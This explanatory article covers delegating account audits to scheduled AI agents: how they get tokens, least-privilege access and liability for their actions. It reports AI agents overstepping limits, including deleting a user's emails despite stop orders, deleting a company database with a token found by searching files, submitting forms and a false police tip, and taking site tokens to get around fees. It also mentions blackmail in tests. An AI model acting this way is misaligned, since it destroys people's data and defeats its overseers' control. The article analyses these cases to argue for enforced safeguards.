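# Delegating AI agents to manage live accounts: scheduled audits, least-privilege access and alert-only reporting

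## How does a scheduled agent get into an account and check it?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, without a person directing each step. A tool can be almost anything a program can run or request, such as a web search, a calculation or a Gmail query. Many agents start when someone types a request, but a scheduled agent starts at set times or when an event occurs, and it often works while its owner is asleep or busy.

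People use scheduled agents for morning briefings and parcel tracking. A small business can also use one to check its email settings, shared files, bills and cloud services. Someone should do this every week, but a small firm can easily leave the task unassigned. An agent that does it needs standing access to live accounts. Most of the difficulty comes from this access, because it may let the agent cause problems as well as notice them.

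### A design studio and its six checks

Suppose a design studio has five staff and no IT department. It uses Google Workspace (Google's paid email, calendar and file storage for organisations), a payments account that clients use to pay invoices, a cloud host for its website and backups, and a domain name for its web and email addresses. The owner wants an agent to watch for six things.

1. New mail-forwarding rules. A forwarding rule sends copies of incoming mail to another address. Someone who breaks into a mailbox once can add such a rule and go on receiving the mail for months, even after the owner changes the password, and the inbox looks the same as ever.
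2. New third-party apps. Each app that somebody at the studio connects to Google has its own access, and may keep it long after that person has forgotten the app. Meta, in its advice to developers who let agents use its services, recommends reviewing such connections every few months and revoking any that are no longer in use.
3. Publicly shared files. With one setting in Google Drive, anyone who has the link can open a file. A designer chooses that setting on a Friday to get a draft to a client and never goes back to undo it.
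4. New administrators, or disabled two-factor login. An administrator can reset other people's passwords, so an unexpected one may mean that an intruder controls the whole account. Two-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Without it, a stolen password is enough.
5. Unusual bills. A jump in the cloud host's bill may come from a test server that somebody forgot to switch off, or from a thief who is running programs at the studio's expense. Either way the cost grows by the day. OpenAI advertises a household version of this check for its "dots", a line of always-on agents: a dot can catch an increase in an internet bill or a subscription.
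6. Expiring domains or failed backups. When a domain lapses, the website and the email go down together, and a stranger who registers the name next can receive the studio's mail, password-reset links included. A failed backup does no visible harm until the day somebody needs it.

In most weeks nothing on this list will have changed, and the owner would soon stop reading weekly reports of no change. So she wants alert-only reporting, where the agent messages her only when a check finds a change that meets a rule she has stated.

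### One run from start to finish

Suppose the agent runs the forwarding check early on Monday. The AI model has no clock, so an ordinary scheduling program stores the job and starts the model at the set time with the owner's saved instructions. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the scheduler runs outside the model, in a control program called the Gateway. The model may also start with no memory of earlier runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, opens a new session for each run of a scheduled task. To know what the settings were last Monday, such a task needs a snapshot, a saved record of them.

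Next, the agent reaches Gmail through a connector, the link that lets an agent call an outside service (some products call it a plugin or app). The connector gives the model a list of operations, such as searching mail or creating a draft. When the model picks one, the connector turns the choice into a request and attaches a token, a digital key that the service issues so that a program can use an account without its password.

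The first thing to check is which actions the agent's connector allows. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists searching, summarising, drafting and replying among the Gmail actions available to Gemini Spark, Google's own agent. A connector could allow all four and still be unable to read the forwarding settings, in which case the agent could not check them, however careful its instructions.

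Gmail then examines the token. If the token is valid and its permissions cover the request, Gmail returns the data, here a list of forwarding addresses. If not, it returns an error. The model reads the reply and judges it against the owner's rule. Say the rule is to report any address outside the studio's domain that was not there last week, and the list holds one address, the accountant's, which has been there since March. The agent sends nothing and the run ends. A second address would have put a message on the owner's phone. (Silence can have worse causes: the timer may have failed, or Gmail may have refused the token.)

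An event can start a run in place of a timer. The outside service sends a notice as soon as something happens, through a mechanism called a webhook, and the notice starts the agent. A timer mostly suits the studio better, since the owner gets no email when someone adds a forwarding rule. Expiring domains are a partial exception. Registrars, the companies that sell domain names, send renewal notices, and a task that starts on mail from the registrar would catch an expiring domain before the next Monday. However, outsiders can also start such a task, because anyone who knows the address can send an email. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes filters by sender and subject, which reduce this risk.

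### How the agent gets its token

A scheduled agent usually gets into an account through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act for her at a service. When the studio's owner connects an agent to Google, the agent's maker sends her to a Google page to sign in. According to Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Client-side Web Applications*, the program can then act for her without handling her password. The page lists the scopes the program wants. Scopes are named permissions, such as "read mail headers", attached to a token that Google issues only after she consents. She can view or revoke that consent at any time, according to Google's *How user authorization works*.

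For unattended work, Google issues two tokens. The access token accompanies each request and expires after an hour. The refresh token lets the program obtain new access tokens, so a background task needs one. Google notes that refresh tokens can expire for various reasons, including policy settings, although *How to Use Google OAuth 2.0 to Access Google APIs*, a tutorial for developers, describes them as valid indefinitely unless the user revokes them. The token's long life and its possible expiry both matter more for a scheduled agent than for one that somebody is watching, because the owner takes a minute to consent and is then absent for months of use. During that time, access may stop because somebody changed a setting for an unrelated reason.

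An API key does a similar job with a simpler setup. (API stands for application programming interface, the means by which programs use a service.) The account holder creates the key in the service's dashboard, as OpenAI's *Developer quickstart* instructs developers to do, and pastes it into the agent's settings. There is no consent page listing the access requested. Some services let the holder restrict a key, while at others it allows everything the account can do. A key typically keeps working until somebody deletes it. The studio may well find that its cloud host and payments account use keys.

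A shared password is worse than either. It has no scopes, so the agent can do whatever the owner can, including changing the password. The owner cannot revoke one holder's access without changing the password for everyone. Sharing a password also tends to interfere with two-factor login, which the owner may be tempted to switch off, and that is one of the things the studio wanted an agent to catch.

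Several new products let an agent use an account through a web browser without showing the model the password. A dot can, with the user's approval, fill in a login from the password manager 1Password. Muse, a personal agent from Meta, keeps credentials in secure storage and uses them without seeing them, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Spark, when it works through the user's own Chrome browser, has access to every site where the user is signed in. Hiding the password from the model is worth doing because the model then cannot leak it. But this does not limit what the agent can do once it is signed in, and neither do OAuth scopes, which do not apply to a signed-in browser. The studio will be tempted to use this route at its domain registrar if the registrar has no connector.

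### Checking, proposing and changing

An agent with access to an account can check it, which means reading and reporting. It can also propose a change, for instance by sending the owner a list of four public files and suggesting she make them private, or it can make the change itself.

An agent needs only read-only access to check an account and propose changes in a message to the owner. Read-only access is permission to view data but not to change, send or delete anything. The owner reads the message and closes the files herself. The agent needs permission to write only if it is to carry out the change after she presses "approve". It then holds that permission all the time, including on the many Mondays when it has nothing to fix.

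Approval steps protect an account, but they run in the agent maker's software. OpenAI says that in ChatGPT, an action that sends a message or changes outside data may require approval, which pauses the task until the user has reviewed it. In Muse, a separate program called the Sentinel stands between the agent and the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the Sentinel allows each action Muse suggests, blocks it or sends it to the user. If such software fails, Gmail will accept an unapproved change when the token carries write permission, but it will refuse any change requested with a read-only token, whatever has gone wrong on the agent's side.

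The same caution applies to the background research that dots do unasked. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that OpenAI restricts this research to read-only tools, which cannot send messages, change app content or control a browser. These limits suit an audit, but they apply to the tools, and the tokens behind them may not be read-only. Dots also have other rules for the work they may do on their own.

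By default, a new scheduled task in Claude Code includes all of the owner's connectors. Anthropic says the model can use any of them during a run, "including writes", and tells users to remove the ones a task does not need. Somebody who sets up an audit in a hurry may skip that step, and a weekly check of the forwarding rules would then be able to post in the company's chat.

### What is on offer in late 2026

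Many of the studio's options appeared or took their present form between May and December 2026. Google announced Gemini Spark on 19 May. SiliconANGLE's *Google's new Gemini Spark is an always-on AI agent* (2026) described it as an assistant that works across Gmail, Docs and Slides and keeps running in the background. In June OpenAI gave ChatGPT's scheduled tasks their own page and expanded what they could do. The monitoring task was the relevant addition for audits. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*, explained that it checks the web or connected apps for changes, remembers previous runs, and notifies the user only when there is something to report. It could run at most once an hour and could not respond to webhooks.

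The webhook limit lasted about two months. On 25 August, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Free Accounts Can Now Access ChatGPT's Upgraded Task Scheduling Tool* that paid accounts could start tasks from activity in Gmail, the workplace chat service Slack, or GitHub, where programmers keep code. These tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day across a user's whole account.

Anthropic offers scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, which is for office work, and in Claude Code, which is for programmers. Cowork's tasks run on Anthropic's computers, so they continue when the user's laptop is closed (*Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*). Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* sets out Spark's timing rules. All four products accept a timed schedule, but they differ mainly in what else can start a run and what can delay one.

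| Product | What starts a run | Most frequent timed run | What can hold a run up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks, from OpenAI | A timer; activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub | Hourly (daily on the free plan) | A pending approval; a period of inactivity |
| Claude Cowork scheduled tasks, from Anthropic | A timer; the user's command | Hourly | A connector tool set to "Always ask" |
| Claude Code scheduled tasks, from Anthropic | A timer; a web request; a GitHub event | Hourly | A permission prompt; hourly caps on GitHub events |
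| Gemini Spark schedules, from Google | A timer; mail that matches a Gmail filter; news on a topic | Hourly | A spent usage allowance; 15 tasks already running |

The other three products work more like a standing assistant than a timetable. Meta launched Muse in the United States in September. It keeps working after the user closes the app and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval. Users choose whether it may only read their mail or also send it, and according to Axios they can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw. OpenClaw has two ways to repeat a job. Its *Cron vs Heartbeat* recommends the scheduler, cron, for work that needs an exact time, and a periodic "heartbeat" for checking several things together, such as looking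 at an inbox and other sources every half hour.

On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer in the cloud, for ChatGPT's Pro and Business Premium subscribers (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). In December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan. Dots were off by default on Enterprise accounts in September but are now on by default, so a company can get them without anyone having decided to.

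The studio doesn't need to run any of its six checks more than once a day, so the hourly limit doesn't affect it. The limit on active tasks could be a problem, because OpenAI allows five on Plus and ten on Business, and six separate checks would exceed the Plus limit. A completed task can also draw on the plan's allowance even when it posts no update.

Gemini Spark may not be available to a business that uses Google Workspace, even though it seems the natural choice for one. In July 2026, according to Google, Spark required a personal Google Account rather than a work or school one. Duke University's *Meet Gemini Spark* (2026) says that, as of May, a preview for Workspace customers was on the way, so the owner would have to check whether it has reached her account.

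She would also have to weigh Google's warning against scheduling tasks that use information, or perform actions, that the user finds sensitive. Google adds that someone who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. Most people would consider a business's list of administrators and its bills sensitive, so following the advice to the letter would rule out the audit. A more workable reading is that a scheduled agent should have permissions so limited that an unintended action cannot do much harm.

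Whichever product she picks, the first run should be manual. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends running a task in an ordinary chat and refining the result before scheduling it. To test the forwarding check, she could first add a harmless rule that forwards to a second address she controls, then see whether the agent finds it.

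## Why is telling the agent the rules not enough?

The studio's owner will probably end her instructions with something like "report what you find and change nothing". That sentence becomes part of the prompt, the text the model works from. It makes an unwanted change less likely, because AI companies train their models to follow instructions. But Gmail never receives the sentence and checks only the token. So a limit in a prompt works only if the model follows it at every step of every run. In 2026, agents broke written limits in several different ways.

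### The inbox deletion

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on keeping AI systems doing what people intend. Early in 2026, she tested OpenClaw on her email. It behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. She then connected her real inbox and told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It deleted more than 200 emails anyway, TechBriefly (2026) reports.

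Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post about it, with a description of her screenshot. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. One had a comment proposing to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, and another had a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and, according to HackerNoon, killed the processes there.

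Her explanation was that the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction disappeared in the process. Compaction, or context compression, generally works like this:

1. The model keeps no memory of its own between steps. At each step the agent's program sends it the record of the job so far, including the owner's messages, the model's earlier tool calls and whatever the tools returned.
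2. The record grows. A search that returns twenty emails adds the text of all twenty.
3. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, its context window. When the record approaches that limit, the program has a model summarise the older part.
4. The program puts the summary in place of the older part and carries on. From then on, the model works from the summary and the most recent messages.

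An instruction the owner gave once, at the start, is in the oldest part of the record. A summary of a clean-up job may well keep the account names and the list of mail to save but drop the instruction to wait. The model then has a half-finished clean-up to complete and no reason to pause.

Yue's account is plausible, but nobody has independently confirmed it, according to CoClaw, an unofficial site about the agent. Yue was not certain of it herself. When another user suggested that OpenClaw's instruction files had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had already deleted every such line she could find but might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

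A read-only token is enough for making suggestions, and it would have prevented the deletion under either explanation because Gmail would have rejected the first command to trash anything. Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days before erasing it, which probably limited the damage.

### Stopping a running agent

Yue's stop messages were prompts too. In some programs, a message sent during a run waits until the run ends. In others, the model reads it at once but may still carry on. The screenshot does not show which happened here. A dependable stop works outside the model, by ending the program or taking away its access.

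The studio's agent will probably run on its maker's computers, so the owner won't be able to stop it at a local machine such as a Mac mini. She should find out in advance where the product lets her cancel a run and where her Google Account lets her revoke the agent's access, and try both. She can do either from a phone. Revoking access is the better fallback because it takes effect at Google, even if the agent's program has hung.

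Even a good stop button requires somebody to be watching, and enough time to press it.

### The database deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to run their bookings. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the company's cloud host, Railway. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. It then deleted the volume, which held the live data, in nine seconds with a single request.

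The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

He had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could delete a volume. He wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), disputes this, since narrower tokens existed for a single workspace or project. This one was account-scoped, the broadest type Railway issues, and gave access to everything in every workspace the account belonged to. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

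But a narrower token might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS. The ones Abdelwahab lists mostly restrict where they work, rather than what they can do there. A token confined to the staging environment would have stopped the deletion, but one for the live project, where PocketOS presumably managed its domains, might have allowed it. Storing the token where the agent couldn't read it would have been safer still, because an agent that can read a computer's files can use any key it finds in them, including keys that nobody meant to give it.

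The agent also had a written rule. When Crane demanded an explanation, it quoted an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, so the rule had apparently not been lost, as Yue's may have been. But git tracks versions of code, and a request to delete a disk at Railway is not a git command. A person would see that the rule was meant to cover such a case. A written rule prevents harm in cases its author did not list only if the model applies it to them.

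Crane called the agent's answer a confession and gave it great weight. Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. That seems right, at least about motive. The model wrote the answer afterwards, from the record of the conversation, for a user who wanted to know which rules it had broken. It would probably have written something similar whatever had caused the deletion. The request and the token's permissions are much firmer evidence.

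A delay before deletion would have been enough by itself. Railway held volumes for 48 hours when customers deleted them on its website, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explains this difference to another customer, whose volume disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

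A separate backup would also have protected the data. Railway stored a volume's backups with the volume, so both seemed to have been deleted together. Railway turned out to keep offsite copies too, and Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies say the data has been recovered. The studio should keep one copy of its backups that none of the agent's tokens can access.

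Cursor advertised guardrails able to block commands that could destroy live systems, but they did not stop this one. Crane concludes that prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits belong in the tokens and the services. He was an angry customer, but Abdelwahab agrees with much of this, writing that a token's permissions should match its task and that destructive actions should be reversible.

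Railway recommends its built-in agent as a safer option because any destructive step is supposed to wait for the user's review. In a support forum post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reports that this agent deleted the database and set up an empty one after being asked to analyse a connection error. This is a single complaint, but the studio will also be asking an agent to look at something and report back.

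### Forms on government websites

An agent can also break a clear rule because it misjudges the situation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's tests and its staff's use of Claude, some of them on federal, state and local agency websites. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Another model had a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one after the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.

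In another case, the rules had a gap. Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, it sent a tip claiming to recall someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. The police system flagged the tip as spam on 18 July, and Anthropic learned of it on 28 September.

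Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The July incidents involved a similar mismatch between the prompts and the actual setup. Anthropic found that the prompts told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were connected.

Most of the controls that would have helped Yue or PocketOS are useless against a public form. The form requires no token, so there is no access to narrow, and a backup cannot unsend a false tip. A stop button doesn't help when nobody notices for ten weeks. The agent has to lack the means to submit the form. Anthropic took this approach when it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also restricted the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages.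 The studio would face the most similar risk with an agent in a signed-in browser at the domain registrar, where the button that transfers a domain may be a click away from the page that shows its expiry date.

Some of the cases show that enforcement can be weak too, because an enforced limit stops only what the software checks. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file that a local government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the server directly. It took another token from a state agency's dashboard and used it to pull data that the agency charges for. The servers accepted these tokens without checking that anyone had paid, so the fee was another rule that visitors were trusted to follow. Several models also used link-shortening services to get around a length limit that Anthropic had built into its fetching tools.

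### Do newer models follow the rules?

There is good evidence that newer models follow instructions better, so an owner might expect this problem to pass. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a rate of destructive behaviour of 18–25% in one set of programming tests, against 40–48% for Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. Both rates are high because the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, which can lead it to behave badly. Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs.

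Written rules do more than these incidents suggest. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu and Zhang (2026) ran four programming agents about 7,500 times on harmless tasks and counted how often they did things the user had not authorised. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what was authorised, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the matched scenarios without that statement. Qu and Zhang interpret this as a problem for testing, because an agent that has the boundary in writing no longer needs to infer it. For the owner, the result is a good reason to write her rules down, but it also suggests that the agent may overstep where she forgets to write one.

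Agents do much worse with vague requests. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on another study, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, which gave three agents 2,208 deliberately underspecified requests about running servers and software. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs broke at least one limit. Warnings about the consequences did little to restrain the agents when the target was unclear.

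The software around the model also matters. In Qu and Zhang's tests, OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for the three more permissive products. Changing the model within a single product changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. It is therefore worth having both a better model and a product that pauses for approval, which a later section covers.

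But models that behave well on average have still misbehaved in individual cases. Mythos Preview, which did much better than Opus 4.6, met an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in the server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation. According to The Jerusalem Post, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has scored perfectly on a test in which the older Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios. Yet Haiku 4.5 went on to send the false police tip. A more capable model can probably also do more damage when it goes wrong, since it finds routes that a weaker one would miss.

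Anthropic has released newer models since, and their failure rates may be lower still, but the damage from each failure would still depend on what the agent's token allows it to do. If the studio's agent ignores its instructions, the owner gets a wrong report or none when its access is read-only, but she may lose a mailbox when it has full access.

### What a clean test run is worth

Yue took the precaution of testing the agent on a small, unimportant inbox first. The test misled her because, according to her, the inbox never filled the context window, so the step that lost her instruction never ran. More weeks of testing on the same inbox would not have revealed the problem.

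Even a realistic trial can miss an agent that occasionally breaks its rule. If an agent breaks its rule in one run out of fifty, its chance of getting through 30 daily runs without a violation is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The owner would more likely than not see a clean month and then leave the agent unsupervised with her accounts.

An enforced limit is easier to test than an instruction. The owner can create a worthless draft email and tell the agent to delete it. She needs to see a Gmail error showing that the token lacks permission, because if the agent merely declines, she learns only that the model followed its instructions this time. Once she has seen that error, she can expect Gmail to block the same request in an inbox of any size, as long as the agent holds only that token.

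## Whose login should the agent use, and who answers for what it does?

A read-only token protects the studio's mailbox only if the agent does not also hold the owner's password. The agent's login also determines whose name appears in the provider's log of sign-ins and changes. When a check finds something wrong, the owner will look in that log to find out who did it.

### Four ways to sign in

The studio could give the agent the owner's password or a token that she authorizes through OAuth. It could also create a separate user account for the agent, with its own address and login, as it would for a sixth employee. In June 2025, PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported that some "digital employees" at financial firms had company logins. Finally, the studio could use a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person and usually signs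 in with a key.

| Arrangement | Name in the provider's log | What the owner can revoke alone | When an employee leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's password | The owner | Nothing; a new password locks out every holder | If the leaver knew the password, the owner must change it, which cuts off the agent too |
| A delegated token | The owner, often with the app's name | That app's access | The agent loses access if the leaver granted the token and the studio closes their account |
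| A separate user account | The agent's account | The whole account, or one app connected to it | The agent keeps working, but the studio must replace any password or login device the leaver held |
| A service account | The service account | The account, or one of its keys | The agent keeps working, and so does any key the leaver copied |

The delegated token suits most of the studio's checks. It costs nothing extra, and the owner can cancel it without affecting anyone else. But it depends on one person's account. If the office manager connects the agent and later leaves, the studio will close her account and the checks will stop, perhaps without anyone noticing. Changing her password can also stop them, because Google then cancels any refresh tokens that cover Gmail.

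A separate account avoids this problem and gives a clearer log. But Google charges for it as for any other user, and someone has to manage its password and second login factor. A service account makes most sense at the cloud host, where programs commonly have their own accounts. It is less attractive for email because, to let it read staff mail, an administrator typically allows it to act as other users across the whole organisation.

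Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named human owner and a written purpose. The owner matters most for separate user accounts and service accounts, which can keep working for years after everyone has forgotten why they exist. Microsoft also warns against sharing one secret among several agents, because this makes revocation slow and incomplete.

### Why a shared password spoils the log

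Suppose Monday's check finds a new forwarding rule, and the log shows that the owner's account created it at 3:10 on Saturday morning. If the agent has its own login, the owner can probably rule out the agent and start looking for an intruder. If the agent uses her password, then she, the agent or a thief could have created the rule.

A shared password defeats both scopes and attribution (matching an action to whoever took it). A service attaches permissions and log entries to the identity that signs in. If the agent uses the owner's password, the service treats them as one identity, so it can't give the agent fewer permissions than the owner or record the agent's actions separately. The agent may also sign in at odd hours from an unfamiliar computer, as an intruder would, and the owner may learn to ignore the resulting security warnings.

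A useful log records more than a name. Microsoft lists the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the item it accessed, the action, the time and any user it was acting for. Microsoft also describes investigations that stall despite having logs, because nobody has settled whether the agent acts as itself or as a user. The studio cannot add fields to Google's log, but it can keep the agent's own run history and compare its times with those in the log. The run history also helps with delegated tokens, since an app's name in a log does not identify which of the app's tasks made the change.

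Password-filling tools, such as the 1Password link for OpenAI's dots, keep the model from leaking the password or typing it into a fake login page. The password manager may also record when it filled in the login, which gives the owner some evidence of her own. But the agent still signs in as the owner, so its actions appear under her name. A provider that forbids others to use her login also has no obvious reason to make an exception just because the model did not see the password.

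### Agents in bank accounts

Banks need to know who ordered a payment. On 22 October 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that major US banks were detecting third-party agents inside customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents their login details and permission to use them, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Her unnamed sources also said that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

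Several banks had already taken a position by then. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not give just any outside agent access. He named Meta's Muse and another agent, Instinct, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Three days later, Citi said it did not allow third-party agents to log in to customers' accounts or transact on its digital platforms.

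Charles Schwab, a broker, was blocking agents too. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, put the number of attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. Bank of America restricted agents' access to deposits. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wanted a human to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Mills's sources said that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking third-party agents. Its spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, but both can be true because a bank can block agents before any of them misbehaves.

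The word "unauthorised" is also disputed. A banking industry source told Reuters that it does not automatically apply when the account holder shared the login voluntarily, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Mills herself told CBS that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts, and were largely following their users' instructions (CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*). She described exceptions, such as an agent that called a bank to complain without first consulting the customer.

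Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money in the cases that Axios and Reuters described. The bank executives who called the situation horrifying were mostly worried about what agents might do next. Wurster's figures are small for a firm with millions of clients, but they cover only the attempts that Schwab recognised. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can be hard to recognise, so people outside the banks don't know how common the practice is, and the banks may not know either.

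### Why banks prefer read-only connections

Mills says most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving towards it, and compares it to the access that budgeting apps such as Quicken already have. Chase customers can share balances through Plaid, which connects bank accounts to other software. Schwab is using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, to build connections that would let outside agents retrieve balances and do research but not move money. That limit would come from the permissions Schwab sets, because MCP does not make a connection read-only by itself.

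AI companies are selling similar tools. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Gemini has a read-only feature for analysing spending through Google Wallet, and that Anthropic launched a comparable tool in November.

This kind of connection addresses several of the banks' problems. The bank can see which company is asking for data, the customer can cancel it without changing her password, and a mistaken agent cannot send a payment through it.

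Limiting agents to read-only access also protects the banks' profits. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move household money from checking accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying between 3.3% and 5%. National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweeping service, Smart Cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. Banks would therefore have a reason to stop outside agents from making transfers even if the agents never made a mistake. Their preference for read-only access is thus weak evidence of how dangerous agents are, though the attribution problem exists whatever the banks' motives.

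David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, defended agents that users have authorised. He argued that most of the activity Axios described was customers sharing credentials with agents such as Muse, which might break a bank's terms but was in no way a cyberattack. He wanted banks to support such agents and cited the example of American Express, whose authorised connection in Muse makes it easy to grant, limit and revoke access. The Blaze (2026) quotes him calling read-only permission "a sensible interim step" and full write access with a user's credentials "a different risk category".

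Sacks and the banks therefore disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both accept read-only access, and the American Express connection Sacks praises is an alternative to handing over a password. They differ mainly over what comes next. Sacks treats read-only access as a step toward agents that can act, while JPMorgan has given no timeline for allowing agents in directly.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

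In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, limit how much a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers. If she reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft, she can lose at most $50. If she waits longer, her loss can reach $500 or more.

But the law defines "unauthorised" narrowly. It excludes a transfer by someone to whom the consumer gave her card, password or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, she is fully liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority she gave. An agent that uses her login to pay the wrong supplier looks a lot like that co-worker, so she would probably bear the loss. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*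 reaches the same conclusion. This is still an argument by analogy, because the rule refers to a person and Congress passed the Act in 1978.

The case is different when a thief steals the password from the agent's maker, because the customer never gave it to the thief. Citi's November terms still make customers responsible if an AI tool leaks their credentials or a hacker breaks into the tool, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. This looks like the most doubtful of the banks' new clauses, because consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Act. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* says more generally that contractual warnings do not automatically make customers responsible for every AI-related loss.

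Other banks have also changed their terms:

- JPMorgan's revised agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027. A customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does.
- PNC's agreement, effective in December, bars third-party agents from transacting unless the bank specifically permits them.
- Wells Fargo chose not to block agents outright. Since 24 November it may treat requests made through an AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

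Wells Fargo already applied a similar rule to human delegates. Its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) held customers responsible for everything their delegates did, including transactions the customers did not want. But the bank could give a delegate a separate login with "View Only" access. The agreement described delegates as persons, so customers could not assume that an AI agent qualified for one.

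The new Wells Fargo terms also require the customer to withdraw an agent's authority in time, keep evidence that she did so and show it to the bank on request. She remains liable until the bank is told. The bank explained to American Banker, as relayed by Realtid, that customers can grant and revoke an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, where it cannot always see the change. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she ordered the agent to stop and it carries on anyway.

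Summer Yue's agent kept working on her email after she told it to stop, so revoking access is safer than giving an order. If the agent uses a delegated token, the owner can cancel its access at the bank or the connecting service and save the confirmation. If it uses a shared password, the owner has to change the password and notify the bank. Either way, the owner should record the date and time.

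The studio has less legal protection than its owner has on personal accounts, because the Act covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A US business relies largely on its contract with the bank and on state commercial law. Under that law, a payment that passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security check can bind the business even if nobody there approved it. Under30CEO's *AI Financial Assistant Risks Shift to You as Banks Rewrite Terms* (2026) recommends low transfer limits, a second approval for payments and instant alerts for outgoing transfers. These precautions make sense for the studio whichever login the agent uses.

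### The right to connect

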